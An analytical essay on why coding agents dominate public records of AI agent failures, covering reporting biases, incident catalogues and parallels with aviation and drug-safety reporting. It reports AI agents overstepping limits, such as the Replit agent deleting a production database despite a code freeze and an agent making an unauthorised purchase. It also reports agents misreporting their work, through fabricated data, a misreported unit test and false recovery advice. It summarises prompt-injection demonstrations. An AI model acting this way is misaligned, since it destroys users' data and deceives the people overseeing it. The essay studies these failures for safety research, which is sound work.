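# Why coding agents dominate the public record of AI agent failures

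## Coding agents, other agents and the public record of failures

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tool calls, such as running a command, sending a message, filling in a form or paying a bill, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. People now use agents to write software, answer customers, shop, sort email and run servers. Some of these agents delete the wrong files or tell people false things, and a fraction of those failures become public. Coding agents make up the largest group of these documented failures, with 67 of the 199 incidents in the catalogue behind Wang, Alam and colleagues' *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026). The count alone doesn't show whether coding agents fail more often, are used more, or have users who are better at spotting and reporting failures.

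### Five kinds of agent

There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, broadly defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, which requires an agent to work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own towards a general goal, change something in the world and cope with unfamiliar tasks. A support bot that looks up one order and quotes one policy meets only the broad definition. That definition is more useful here because a comparison with customer service would be odd without such bots.

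The comparison covers five kinds of agent, sorted by the work they mainly do.

| Kind | Main work | An ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Writes, changes or runs software for a developer | Fix a bug and run the tests |
| Customer-service agent | Answers or acts for an organisation's customers | Tell a shopper whether she can return a coat |
| Browser agent | Operates websites for a user | Fill an online grocery basket and pay |
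| Office agent | Handles email, files, calendars and documents, at work or at home | Sort a crowded inbox |
| Operations agent | Runs business or technical processes, such as payments, orders or cloud servers | Match an invoice to an order and pay it |

Coding agents overlap with other kinds of agents. Staufer and colleagues leave out tools that only write code but include Claude Code, because it can do general work by writing programs. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Code removed the live servers of DataTalks.Club, a site for data courses. A coding agent was doing an operations agent's job there, so anyone who counts such cases has to choose which category to put them in.

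### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent about nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. Replit's customers create and run software in a web browser. Lemkin described what he wanted in ordinary language and the agent wrote the program, a practice called "vibe coding". He posted about it on X nearly every day, at first with delight. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used and did not mind that it had cost him more than $600 in extra charges within a few days.

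On 17 or 18 July (news accounts differ by a day), Lemkin complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with made-up data and reports, and had misreported a unit test, a check on one small piece of a program. He then found that his production database, the live one that had held the real records, was empty.

He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the rule as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". But the freeze was only an instruction to the agent. In its own account, SaaStr says a true freeze was impossible to enforce on Replit at the time. It also admits that its team had not realized that the preview and live versions of the app shared a single database. When queries to that database came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands that deleted 1,206 records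 of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

When asked directly whether it had deleted the database during the freeze, the agent said yes, listed the instructions it had broken and, at Lemkin's request, scored the disaster at 95 out of 100. It also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data because every version was gone. He tried anyway, and on 19 July he reported that the restoration had worked. SaaStr attributes the bad advice to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups. SaaStr also accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, but the published exchange supports that accusation less clearly than it supports the false advice about recovery. The most quoted detail, that the agent "panicked", deserves little weight because a language model's explanation of its own conduct is more generated text.

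Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a 20 July post on X, reproduced by NDTV, that the agent had "deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, and said Replit would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Lemkin reported the same day that the agent had broken the freeze again.

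No attacker was involved. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction, the agent had a standing rule against making changes, a task that seemed to require changing the database, and the credentials to do it.

### A failure nobody reports

In an invented case, for comparison, a woman buys boots from an online shop and decides after twenty days that they pinch. The shop's written policy gives her thirty days to return them, but its customer-service agent tells her the limit is fourteen. She keeps the boots, and the shop's software marks the conversation as resolved.

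Lemkin could hardly have missed the agent's failure, because the data was gone. The woman with the boots sees a polite, plausible answer that looks the same to her as a correct one. This is a silent failure, meaning that nobody affected recognises it when it happens. The shop doesn't recognise it either, and counts her as a success in its figures.

The coding agent's failure was also easier to document. Lemkin had the whole conversation with the agent on his screen, and he posted screenshots of it. In the boots case, the transcript of the customer's conversation with the agent is in the shop's files. To find the mistake, someone at the shop would have to compare the transcript with the refund policy, and they would need a reason to look.

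Lemkin published to an audience that was already following his experiment day by day, and his complaint got him an apology, a refund and a better product. The customer doesn't know she lost anything, so she has nothing to complain about. If the shop finds the error, it has good reason to correct the agent quietly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) predicts that concern for reputation will keep suppressing such reports, and notes that nobody collects reports of the subtler failures that organisations discover internally.

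The two cases differ in more than the kind of agent involved. Lemkin was an investor, and many professional developers could not have publicised a failure as he did. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects cases of agents acting against their users' wishes from posts on X, notes that confidentiality stops developers inside companies from sharing transcripts. Coding agents can also fail silently, by leaving a bug that surfaces long after anyone remembers who wrote the line. Other kinds of agent sometimes fail visibly, and the person affected, unlike most users, is well placed to publicise it. An office agent deleted the emails of the director of alignment at Meta, whose job is to study how AI systems go wrong. OpenAI's browser agent Operator made an unauthorised purchase of $31.43 for Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, and the case is now in the AI Incident Database's *AI agent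 systems* listing.

### Where public records come from

Press coverage turned Lemkin's posts into a lasting record. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that takes submissions from anyone, lists The Register's story as one of five reports on Incident 1152. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, also has an entry in its monitor, which draws on news coverage. Some details were wrong in these accounts and in other coverage. Fortune (2025) called Lemkin a software engineer. NDTV reported the loss of an entire code base, but the agent had deleted data. The AI-generated text in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the data loss as permanent, though Lemkin got the data back.

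This is not unusual. When Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed sources available, they corrected 76, mostly for a wrong number, date or model name. Two records conflicted with their sources outright. One was based on a headline saying that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed people instead.

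News coverage also varies with interest in AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposite effects on the AI Incident Database: reports increase when AI is in the public eye, but individual cases become less newsworthy as the technology becomes routine. A rising or falling count may therefore reflect editors' interest as much as the behaviour of agents.

Social media posts come earlier in the chain and often carry more detail, including screenshots, but they come from a narrow group. According to *Scheming in the wild*, a case turns up on X only if the behaviour is dramatic enough to post about and the user has the technical knowledge to understand it, no duty of confidentiality, and an X account.

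Issue trackers are especially well suited to recording the failures of coding agents. They are public pages, often on the code-sharing site GitHub, where users report faults to a product's makers. Users of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI have filed thousands of these reports. Developers already report faults as part of their job. The woman with the boots could at best fill in a complaints form that nobody outside the shop would read.

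Companies also publish reports, as Replit and SaaStr both did after the deletion. These reports can establish facts that outsiders can't, but they are mostly voluntary, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) finds no security reporting standard for AI agents that would specify what they should contain. Routine safety disclosure is also limited. Staufer and colleagues looked for safety information on 30 prominent agents and found nothing public for 135 of 240 items. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* observes that when AI developers do release regular figures on misuse, the totals depend on how much a company invests in detection and combine harms that happened with harms the company prevented.

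Courts and regulators produce fewer but better records, because they can demand documents that a company would rather keep private. However, someone has to bring the matter to them first. In September 2026, the Australian government opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent entered government health portals. An incident like this is more likely to lead to an official inquiry than a problem with a small purchase.

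The remaining source is research, where, unlike in the others, a documented failure may have no victim. In June 2025 researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data through prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classifies the Copilot case as a demonstration, because there was no documented harm to customers, and the Replit case, in which a database was lost, as realised harm. A list that doesn't make this distinction counts both as the same kind of event.

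Each of these routes depends on someone noticing what happened, keeping a record of it and passing it on. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes these steps in turn, and incidents can be lost at each one.

### Over-represented relative to what?

Coding agents are over-represented in the public record if their share of documented failures exceeds their share of a chosen baseline. The claim is meaningless unless the baseline is named. Dividing the first share by the second gives a representation ratio, which is above 1 when coding agents are over-represented and below 1 when they are under-represented.

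The yardstick most people probably have in mind is the share of all failures that happen, reported or not. Suppose that $F$ failures of one kind occur and that each has a probability $p$ of reaching the public record. About $pF$ of them become documented. If $\bar{p}$ is the average reporting probability over agents of every kind, the representation ratio works out at

$$\frac{p}{\bar{p}},$$

which is how much likelier a failure of this kind is to become public than the average failure. Some made-up numbers show how far this can bend the picture. Let coding agents fail 1,000 times, with one failure in 100 reported, and customer-service agents fail 10,000 times, with one in 5,000 reported. The record then holds ten coding failures and two customer-service failures. Coding agents supply 83% of the record and 9% of the failures, a ratio of about 9.

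Nobody can do this calculation with real numbers, because nobody outside the companies knows $F$ or $p$. Collecting more reports does not help much. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates, but they stress that overlap between sources cannot show how many events never became public. They cite as a precedent NASA's voluntary reporting system for flight safety, which carries a similar warning that its reports cannot show how often the events they describe happen overall.

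A second measure is the share of people affected, which matters because one catalogue entry can involve one person or thousands. In the Replit deletion, one user was working with the agent, but the database held the records of more than a thousand executives. A wrong refund rule might cost each customer very little but affect everyone who asks. Kumar and colleagues create one record for each event or campaign, however many victims it has, and no public source counts the people affected by each kind of agent.

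Share of use is the only yardstick with even a rough public measurement. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API in late 2025 and early 2026, and classified nearly half as software engineering. No other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Coding agents were involved in 67 of the 199 incidents, or about 34%. Dividing that by their share of use gives a representation ratio of roughly 0.7, so by this measure they are under-represented in the record.

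The result is fragile because the sample covers only one provider and counts actions, when jobs or people might be a better unit. A coding agent that edits files and reruns tests may make 200 tool calls to fix one bug, while a customer-service agent may need two to answer one customer. In that example, coding accounts for 99% of the tool calls but only half of the jobs.

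## How failures are filtered before they become public

The reporting probability combines the probabilities of five events. Someone must notice that something went wrong, attribute it to the agent and have evidence of it. Someone willing and permitted to publish that evidence must then do so, and whoever compiles the record must find it. Coding agents' failures are probably more likely to pass each step, and because the probabilities multiply, small differences at each step can produce a large difference overall.

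### Where failures drop out

Mistakes are unusually easy to notice in software development. A broken program often fails to run at all. Developers also write tests, like the unit test that Replit's agent misreported, and many teams run them after every change. Tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, so they miss many others. Version control, which stores successive versions of a project's files, lets a developer see exactly which lines an agent changed. The woman with the boots had no comparable way to check the agent's answer, since she had asked because she did not know the returns policy.

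People who notice a problem may still blame the wrong thing. When the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid tablet, changed its formulation, some patients in New Zealand developed symptoms they couldn't explain. Medsafe, the country's medicines regulator, found that many of them did not at first suspect the tablets because they had been stable on their doses for years or even decades. A developer who finds a folder missing ten minutes after setting an agent to work has far fewer possible causes to consider. A shopper who is refused a refund may blame the shop's policy, or herself for missing the deadline, and may not know that she was talking to software. People can also wrongly blame an agent, as a headline did for the deletion of the Swedish television season.

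Evidence is easier to get in coding because nearly everything the agent does there is text, such as commands, error messages and altered lines, which the developer can copy or screenshot. People who collect failure reports then exclude those without evidence. Kumar and colleagues set aside 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source. *Scheming in the wild* collects only posts that contain an image or a link to a shared conversation, and it scores each post from 0 to 9. An unsupported claim scores 2, and a case needs a 5 to count. A collection with rules like these would exclude a shopper's accurate account of what an agent told her over the phone.

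A failure becomes public only when someone has both a motive and permission to publish it. A developer who posts a fault on an issue tracker may get it fixed, and other users who have hit the same fault can add details. Employers' confidentiality rules stop many developers from posting, but Lemkin, for one, was free to post everything he saw. In customer service, the party with a motive to publish usually isn't the one with the evidence. *When AI Fails, What's Next* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) observes that corporate denial protects a company's reputation but delays the feedback that regulators and the public need, and a company's silence does the same.

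People who compile AI failures tend to search where technical people post. *Scheming in the wild* searched only X, and acknowledges that this may over-represent coding agents because X's users lean towards technology professionals and AI enthusiasts. It proposes adding Reddit and GitHub, though GitHub would probably increase the skew. Kumar and colleagues searched more widely, but in English. Their list of channels includes security advisories and coding-agent reports but has no channel for customer service, although failures there can still come in through the press and the courts. A single prolific publisher can also shape a catalogue. Kumar and colleagues warn that "counts track who publishes" because one independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted.

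### A worked example

If $N$ is the number of tasks that agents of one kind carry out, $f$ the share of those tasks that fail and $p$ the reporting probability, then the expected number of records is

$$R = N \times f \times p, \qquad p = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5.$$

Each of the five factors is the chance that a failure passes one stage, given that it has passed all the earlier ones. Multiplying five separate averages, each taken over all failures, would give the wrong answer because the stages are related. For example, a deleted database is easy to notice and easy to blame on the agent, and it makes a good post.

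Suppose coding agents and customer-service agents each carry out a million tasks. Coding agents fail at 2% of theirs, half the 4% rate of customer-service agents. All the figures in this example, including the chances of passing each stage, are invented.

| Stage | Coding | Customer service | Coding ÷ customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the failure | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| They attribute it to the agent | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
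| They have evidence | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Somebody publishes it | 0.01 | 0.002 | 5 |
| A compiler finds it | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| All five | 0.00216 | 0.000012 | 180 |

The 20,000 coding failures produce about 43 records ($20{,}000 \times 0.00216 = 43.2$), and the 40,000 customer-service failures produce about half a record ($40{,}000 \times 0.000012 = 0.48$). Coding agents, the safer kind, end up with about 90 times as many records as customer-service agents.

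No stage favours coding by more than a factor of five, and two favour it by less than a factor of two. The result does not depend on developers being keen to complain, because coding would still have 18 times as many records if customers published their evidence as often as developers do.

The 40,000 customer-service failures produce an average of 0.48 records in the catalogue, so it could easily contain none. If each failure has the same small chance of reaching the catalogue, independently of the others, the probability that none do is $e^{-0.48}$, or about 62%.

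### Running the formula backwards

Readers of a catalogue usually want to go the other way, from records to failure rates. Rearranging the formula gives $f = R/(Np)$, and for two kinds of agent, coding ($c$) and customer service ($s$), the comparison is

$$\frac{f_c}{f_s} = \frac{R_c}{R_s} \times \frac{N_s}{N_c} \times \frac{p_s}{p_c}.$$

The first ratio on the right comes from the catalogue and the second from usage data, but neither source gives the third. Anyone who ignores reporting in effect sets the third ratio to 1, even if their figures for records and usage are excellent. In the example, they would conclude that coding agents fail 90 times as often as customer-service agents, when coding agents actually fail half as often.

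Rough estimates for each stage are of limited help. Suppose a researcher could estimate coding's advantage at each of the five stages to within a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which would be difficult. If the errors all ran in the same direction, they would multiply to a factor of $1.5^5$, or about 7.6. The true ratio of reporting probabilities could lie anywhere between 24 and about 1,370. Coding agents might fail almost four times as often as customer-service agents or only a fifteenth as often, so the researcher could not say which kind was safer.

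Public records can still support some comparisons. If two coding agents have similar users who post in similar places, their reporting probabilities may be close enough that a large difference in records per task reflects a difference in failure rates. Comparisons between different kinds of agent are the least reliable, because the users, the evidence and the places to complain all differ.

### Which coding failures get through

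Even among failures of the same kind of agent, some are more likely to be reported than others. Suppose that 200 of the 20,000 coding failures in the example are sudden deletions, and that one in ten of those reaches the record, making 20 records. The other 19,800 failures, mostly quieter ones such as a wrong calculation or a weakened security check, produce the remaining 23. Deletions then make up nearly half of the record, although they are only 1% of the failures.

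A subtle bug is less likely than a deletion to become public, partly because it is harder to trace to an agent. By the time someone notices the bug, several people and agents may have edited the same file, and the conversation that produced it may be gone. People notice a deletion within minutes, usually while the agent's commands are still on the screen.

Search methods can further favour conspicuous failures. The queries behind *Scheming in the wild* looked for posts that mentioned AI along with either words for deceptive or disobedient behaviour or expressions of shock, surprise or fear. People rarely react that way to small mistakes such as rounding errors. The paper also reports no clear cases of unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's stated reasoning differs from the process that produced its answer, and suggests that such cases may be too subtle to notice outside an experiment. Their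 absence is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. For the same reason, a collection with many reports of deleted databases is a poor guide to which mistakes coding agents make most often.

### Fifty years of aviation reports

Aviation has had this problem since 1976, when the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to confidentially report incidents they were involved in or saw. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, pays for the system, but NASA runs it.

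NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is designed mainly to make people more willing to disclose incidents. According to the FAA, a person who reports an incident within ten days receives limited immunity from enforcement, and NASA may not pass on anything that would identify those involved. NASA ASRS's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* argues that people will generally share what they know if doing so cannot bring them disciplinary or legal trouble. Nothing in the public record of AI agents offers developers or companies comparable protection in exchange for reporting failures.

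The bargain brought in many reports, including 30,303 in 1993 that described 24,348 separate incidents, but it did not make them representative. In a note on its statistics from that period, NASA ASRS adds to its warning about frequency that it cannot be certain the share of incidents reported has stayed constant. The note describes two biases, and both have close counterparts among AI agents.

About 96% of the reports came from pilots and roughly 3% from controllers, so the database holds far more pilot errors than controller errors. This does not show that pilots are more careless. Developers may likewise file more reports than users of other agents. The other bias came from computers at the FAA's control centres, which were very good at detecting aircraft that strayed from their altitude or track and came too close to another, so a disproportionate number of reports described those errors.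 Automated tests may similarly make the coding agent faults they can detect more prominent than the rest.

The one firm conclusion NASA draws from the counts is that at least 29,434 altitude overshoots took place between 1987 and 1992, because pilots and others reported that many. In the formula, $p$ cannot exceed 1, so $R$ cannot be larger than the number of failures, $N \times f$. A minimum can be enough to show that a problem exists and needs attention. But comparing two minimums doesn't show which problem is more common, since either may be just below the true number or far below it. The FAA similarly warns against using the reports for distributions or trends, and recommends them for identifying hazards that deserve further study.

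NASA also tried to measure how often safety problems actually occurred. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, the agency's managers knew that voluntary reports could not support statistical comparisons, so they designed a survey to complement them, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service. Interviewers would question a sample of pilots whether or not they had anything to report, which in principle removes the bias that arises when only some pilots choose to come forward. The survey ran from April 2001 to December 2004 and reached more than 29,000 pilots.

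When the National Research Council reviewed the data from the survey of pilots, it found implausible answers and a biased sample. Wood (2009), in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, reported the council's conclusion that nobody should use the survey to measure rates or trends in safety. *Aviation Safety*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, judged the survey's planning sound but warned that the data might not represent the pilots they were meant to describe. A survey of people who use AI agents would face the same difficulty with sampling, and would miss silent failures altogether.

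### Drug side effects and measured under-reporting

Drug safety researchers have gone further and measured the reporting probability. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects to national centres, mostly voluntarily. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for side effects and then checked how many had been reported to the official system. In the median study, 94% had not been reported.

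The spread matters more here than the median. In the middle half of the studies, under-reporting ranged from 82% to 98%, so the probability of a harm being reported ranged from 18% down to 2%. If two equally harmful drugs were at those two levels, one would get nine times as many reports as the other. Some of the spread may come from differences in the studies' methods, but anyone who wanted to compare raw counts would have to show that very little of it came from real differences in reporting.

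Severe drug reactions often go unreported too. In general practice, Hazell and Shakir found under-reporting of 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones, so a serious reaction was about four times as likely to be reported as side effects overall. In hospitals, 95% of serious reactions went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Of 674 episodes over six years, 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, by contrast, staff reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions. The Canadian cases can hardly have gone unnoticed, so the failure to report them must have come later, when someone had to suspect a drug or fill in a form. A dramatic failure by an AI agent can also go unreported because nobody suspects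 the agent or files a report, particularly inside a company.

Whether a failure gets reported depends partly on who encounters it. In *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) set out to update an earlier review that had found a strong link between under-reporting and health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. If trained professionals differ this much in whether they report, developers and shoppers probably do too.

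Reports also surge after publicity. In 2017 New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted about 6 reports of side effects per month before any media coverage. In the four months when television news covered patients' complaints, the average was 79. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the bulletins had mentioned, rose from 0.4 per month to 24. When the coverage stopped, reporting fell to roughly its earlier level. A larger surge occurred in France the same year, after a change to the formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects, 42% of all those collected that year, and researchers could find no pharmacological explanation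 for the surge.

MacKrill and colleagues attribute the venlafaxine surge to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect harm feel symptoms, or blame the drug for symptoms they would have had anyway. Publicity may therefore have changed how patients felt as well as how many of them reported it. News coverage can't make an agent delete a file in this way, but it could lead a user to blame an agent for a file that somebody else removed, and it could prompt developers who had dismissed a deletion as minor to post about it. So a burst of similar reports after a famous case is weak evidence that the failure has become more common.

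Collecting more reports has not removed these problems. In *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, Lakhan (2026) analysed the public dashboard that the US Food and Drug Administration opened in March 2026, which covers more than 32 million reports. But *Characterization of Antineoplastic Agents Inducing Taste and Smell Disorders* points out that nobody can calculate true rates from the underlying database, because it does not show how many people took each drug.

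One response is disproportionality analysis, which needs no denominator. It checks whether a reaction makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. The number of people taking each drug cancels out. The reporting probability also cancels out if it is one factor for the drug multiplied by another for the reaction. Publicity about one reaction to one drug breaks that condition. *Alopecia Risk With GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists* found a jump in reports of hair loss with two weight-loss and diabetes drugs around the time the FDA flagged the problem, and could not rule out media attention as the cause. The same method could compare the mix of failures between coding and customer-service agents, but only if deletions were more likely to be reported than false statements by the same factor for both. That is doubtful, because a developer can often test a false statement about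 code, while a customer usually has to trust what the agent says.

The other response is to look for side effects instead of waiting for reports. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022), a study by employees of a drug maker, did this for a glaucoma treatment and a brand of artificial tears. It estimated the reporting probability by dividing the number of reactions reported voluntarily per 10,000 daily doses sold by the number that an active study had found per 10,000 doses used. For AI agents, the equivalent would be to draw a random sample of transcripts, have people check each one for failures, and count how many of those failures anyone had made public. With reporting probabilities as low as those in the invented example, the sample would have to be enormous to contain even one published case,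 so researchers would probably have to estimate the stages separately. They would also need companies to share the transcripts.

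## What incident catalogues contain

Until companies share transcripts on that scale, anyone studying how agents fail has to rely heavily on incident catalogues, which are collections of documented failures gathered and labelled under written rules. Coding agents account for about a twentieth of the recent entries in one catalogue and more than half of a reasonable selection from another. Much of the difference comes from where the compilers looked and what they chose to count.

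### A third of one catalogue, or more than half

The best catalogue for comparing kinds of agent is ROGUE-AI, which Wang and colleagues compiled to rebuild reported incidents and test their causes. They had AI agents search the web in six rounds. In the first round, eight agents each followed a written brief on one area of agent use, and the later rounds ran fixed sets of queries. The searches found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and 244 passed a check against more detailed sources. Wang and colleagues then kept the 199 incidents that they could reproduce without training a model and in which an action the agent chose had caused the harm. This excluded faults in a company's own infrastructure and cases where an agent did exactly what a malicious owner wanted.

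Two AI models labelled each incident with a setting (roughly, the kind of agent involved) and one root cause, and a third model settled disagreements. The totals in the table below are sums of the paper's incident counts for each combination of setting and cause. "Outside influence" covers incidents in which the agent followed instructions planted in something it read, used a malicious or altered tool, or, in one case, gave in to persuasion.

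| Setting | Incidents | Outside influence | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 67 | 31 | 36 |
| Vendor evaluations (AI companies' tests of their models) | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Tool supply chain (add-ons that agents install or call) | 28 | 26 | 2 |
| Enterprise (agents inside a company's systems) | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| Browser | 17 | 12 | 5 |
| Personal assistant | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Payments and trading | 10 | 5 | 5 |
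| Several agents working together | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Customer-facing | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Cloud operations | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 199 | 104 | 95 |

Enterprise and personal-assistant cases, the closest match to the work of office agents, together make up 16% of the catalogue. Payments and cloud cases, which belong to operations agents, make up 6%. Customer-service agents account for five incidents, or 2.5%. The eight briefs probably turned up more cases from these smaller settings than a general search would have, so coding's 34% may understate its share of all findable incidents.

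Coding agents' share also depends on which incidents count. A study of what goes wrong in ordinary work would leave out the 104 cases of outside influence and the 30 evaluations. Of the remaining 65 incidents, 36, or 55%, involve coding agents. Wang and colleagues don't give this figure, but it follows from their table. Anthropic found that nearly half of tool calls are for software engineering. Relative to that share, leaving out those cases moves coding agents from under-represented, with a ratio of about 0.7, to slightly over-represented, at about 1.1.

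The share of cases involving coding agents varies by cause. Coding agents account for 21 of the 25 "wrong target" cases, in which an agent acted on the wrong database, folder, recipient or amount, and six of the eight cases in which an agent broke an explicit rule. They account for only one of the 27 "goal overreach" cases, in which an agent went beyond its task to reach its goal, because 21 of those come from vendor evaluations.

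None of the six cases of fabrication comes from coding, but this is poor evidence that coding agents seldom make things up. The catalogue assigns each incident only one root cause, the one closest to the agent's harmful decision, so fabrication that accompanies a deletion isn't counted. For example, the agent that deleted Lemkin's database had also given him made-up data.

These figures are less reliable than they look. When a model relabelled 72 of the incidents without seeing the first labels, it chose the same cause for 55. One of the researchers also checked the labels for cause and presence of an attacker by hand in 30 incidents and agreed with all of them, but did not check the setting label, which the coding share depends on.

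Coding's share of the catalogue also depends on how Wang and colleagues classified the incidents. They give the DataTalks.Club deletion as an example of a wrong target, but their cloud-operations row has no wrong-target cases, so they must have counted this operations job as coding. They also seem to have put some coding incidents in other categories. Their example for the tool supply chain, an add-on that changed after the user had approved it, comes from Cursor, a coding tool. If all 28 supply-chain cases involved coding agents, coding's share would be 48%.

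### The incidents that did real harm

Of the 199 incidents, 72 caused harm "in the wild", meaning to real people or organisations. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases, and 62 of the 72 had no attacker. Wang and colleagues break the 72 down by cause but not by setting, so the paper does not directly give the share that occurred in coding.

The published counts put coding agents' share of the 72 cases between 33% and 58%. The 72 include 23 wrong-target cases, and only four wrong-target cases in the whole catalogue come from outside coding, so at least 19 of the 23 involve coding agents. By the same reasoning, at least five of the seven cases in which an agent broke an explicit rule also involve coding agents, which brings the minimum to 24. The maximum is 42, if every remaining case that could involve a coding agent does.

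That range is too wide to tell whether coding is more prominent among real harms than in the catalogue as a whole. But the true figure is probably well above the minimum, because it could be that low only if the coding cases with causes other than a wrong target did no harm beyond a few broken rules.

The share of incidents that involve an adversary has also fallen quickly. It was 50 of the 63 eligible incidents in 2025 and 59 of 136 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents without an adversary rose from 13 to 77. Someone who read only the 2025 incidents might have concluded that agents seldom cause trouble on their own. The catalogue doesn't record how much agents were used, so the rise doesn't show that they had started to fail more often.

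### Attacks that researchers staged

Security researchers supply much of what is publicly known about agents outside coding. In ROGUE-AI, 89 incidents are attacks that researchers demonstrated on products already on sale, and 76 of those are prompt injections. Only two of the 72 incidents that did harm in the wild were prompt injections.

Outside influence explains 15 of the 17 enterprise incidents and 12 of the 17 browser incidents, but fewer than half of the coding incidents. Researchers presumably choose to study agents that read material from strangers, such as emails and web pages, because an attacker could plant instructions there. The record of enterprise and browser agents therefore mostly describes what an expert could make them do, and contains much less about how they fail when nobody is trying to trick them.

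The Agent Incident Registry, compiled by Kumar and colleagues, holds 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers reduced these from 602 candidates found through 17 search channels. Of the 487 records, 285 are responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities or demonstrations by researchers, and only five of those involved actual harm. The other 202 are attacks seen in the wild and failures that involved no attacker, and 179 of those involved actual harm.

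Kumar and colleagues tested how much the registry depends on its most prolific sources. They took the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 81 of which (24%) involved realised harm. Removing the largest source, a security research site called Embrace the Red, raised the share to 31%, because none of its 75 records involved realised harm. Removing the ten largest sources, which supplied 170 of the 336 records but only 14 of the 81 involving realised harm, raised it to 40%. The test shows that a few prolific sources can shift a catalogue's main figure by 16 percentage points. These percentages are not estimates of how often agents do harm, and Kumar and colleagues do not treat the 40% as a correction of the 24%.

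This can also create apparent differences between kinds of agent. Among the same 336 records, realised harm occurred in 8% of those about assistants, the least autonomous systems, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous ones. This gap doesn't show that autonomy is dangerous, because 76 of the 83 assistant records came from disclosures and demonstrations, which almost never involve harm, compared with 26 of the 59 records for fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full registry as if every group had the same mix of disclosure routes, they got 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. The raw share of harmful incidents could also be misleading when comparing coding agents with office agents.

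The Agent Incident Registry does not yet report what share of its records involve coding agents, so that share cannot be compared with ROGUE-AI's. Kumar and colleagues label each record with one or more of twelve "attack surfaces", including coding agent, browser agent and enterprise assistant. Visitors to the registry's website can filter records by surface, but the paper does not report a count for each. There is no customer service surface, so a support bot would have to go under consumer chatbot, enterprise assistant or "other".

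The registry also includes 44 records of physical systems that don't use generative AI. Of these, 43 involved actual harm, so the registry's overall share of harmful incidents partly reflects machines very unlike a coding agent or support bot. Kumar and colleagues also declare a conflict of interest, because their employer sells security products for agents.

### What AI companies publish about their own agents

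AI companies produce another large group of records by testing their own models and describing what went wrong. These tests account for 30 of ROGUE-AI's incidents. Public documents from AI companies also supply more than half of METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

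METR found 18 of the 44 incidents in its own evaluations. Another 24 came from the public documents, and METR believes most of those happened during real use. Participating companies shared the last two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports a developer publishes about a model's testing and behaviour. The other three came from a single OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's system cards therefore supply nearly half of the list. Public documents from Google and Meta, which also took part in the pilot, supply none of it, so ranking the companies by these numbers would penalise the one that disclosed the most.

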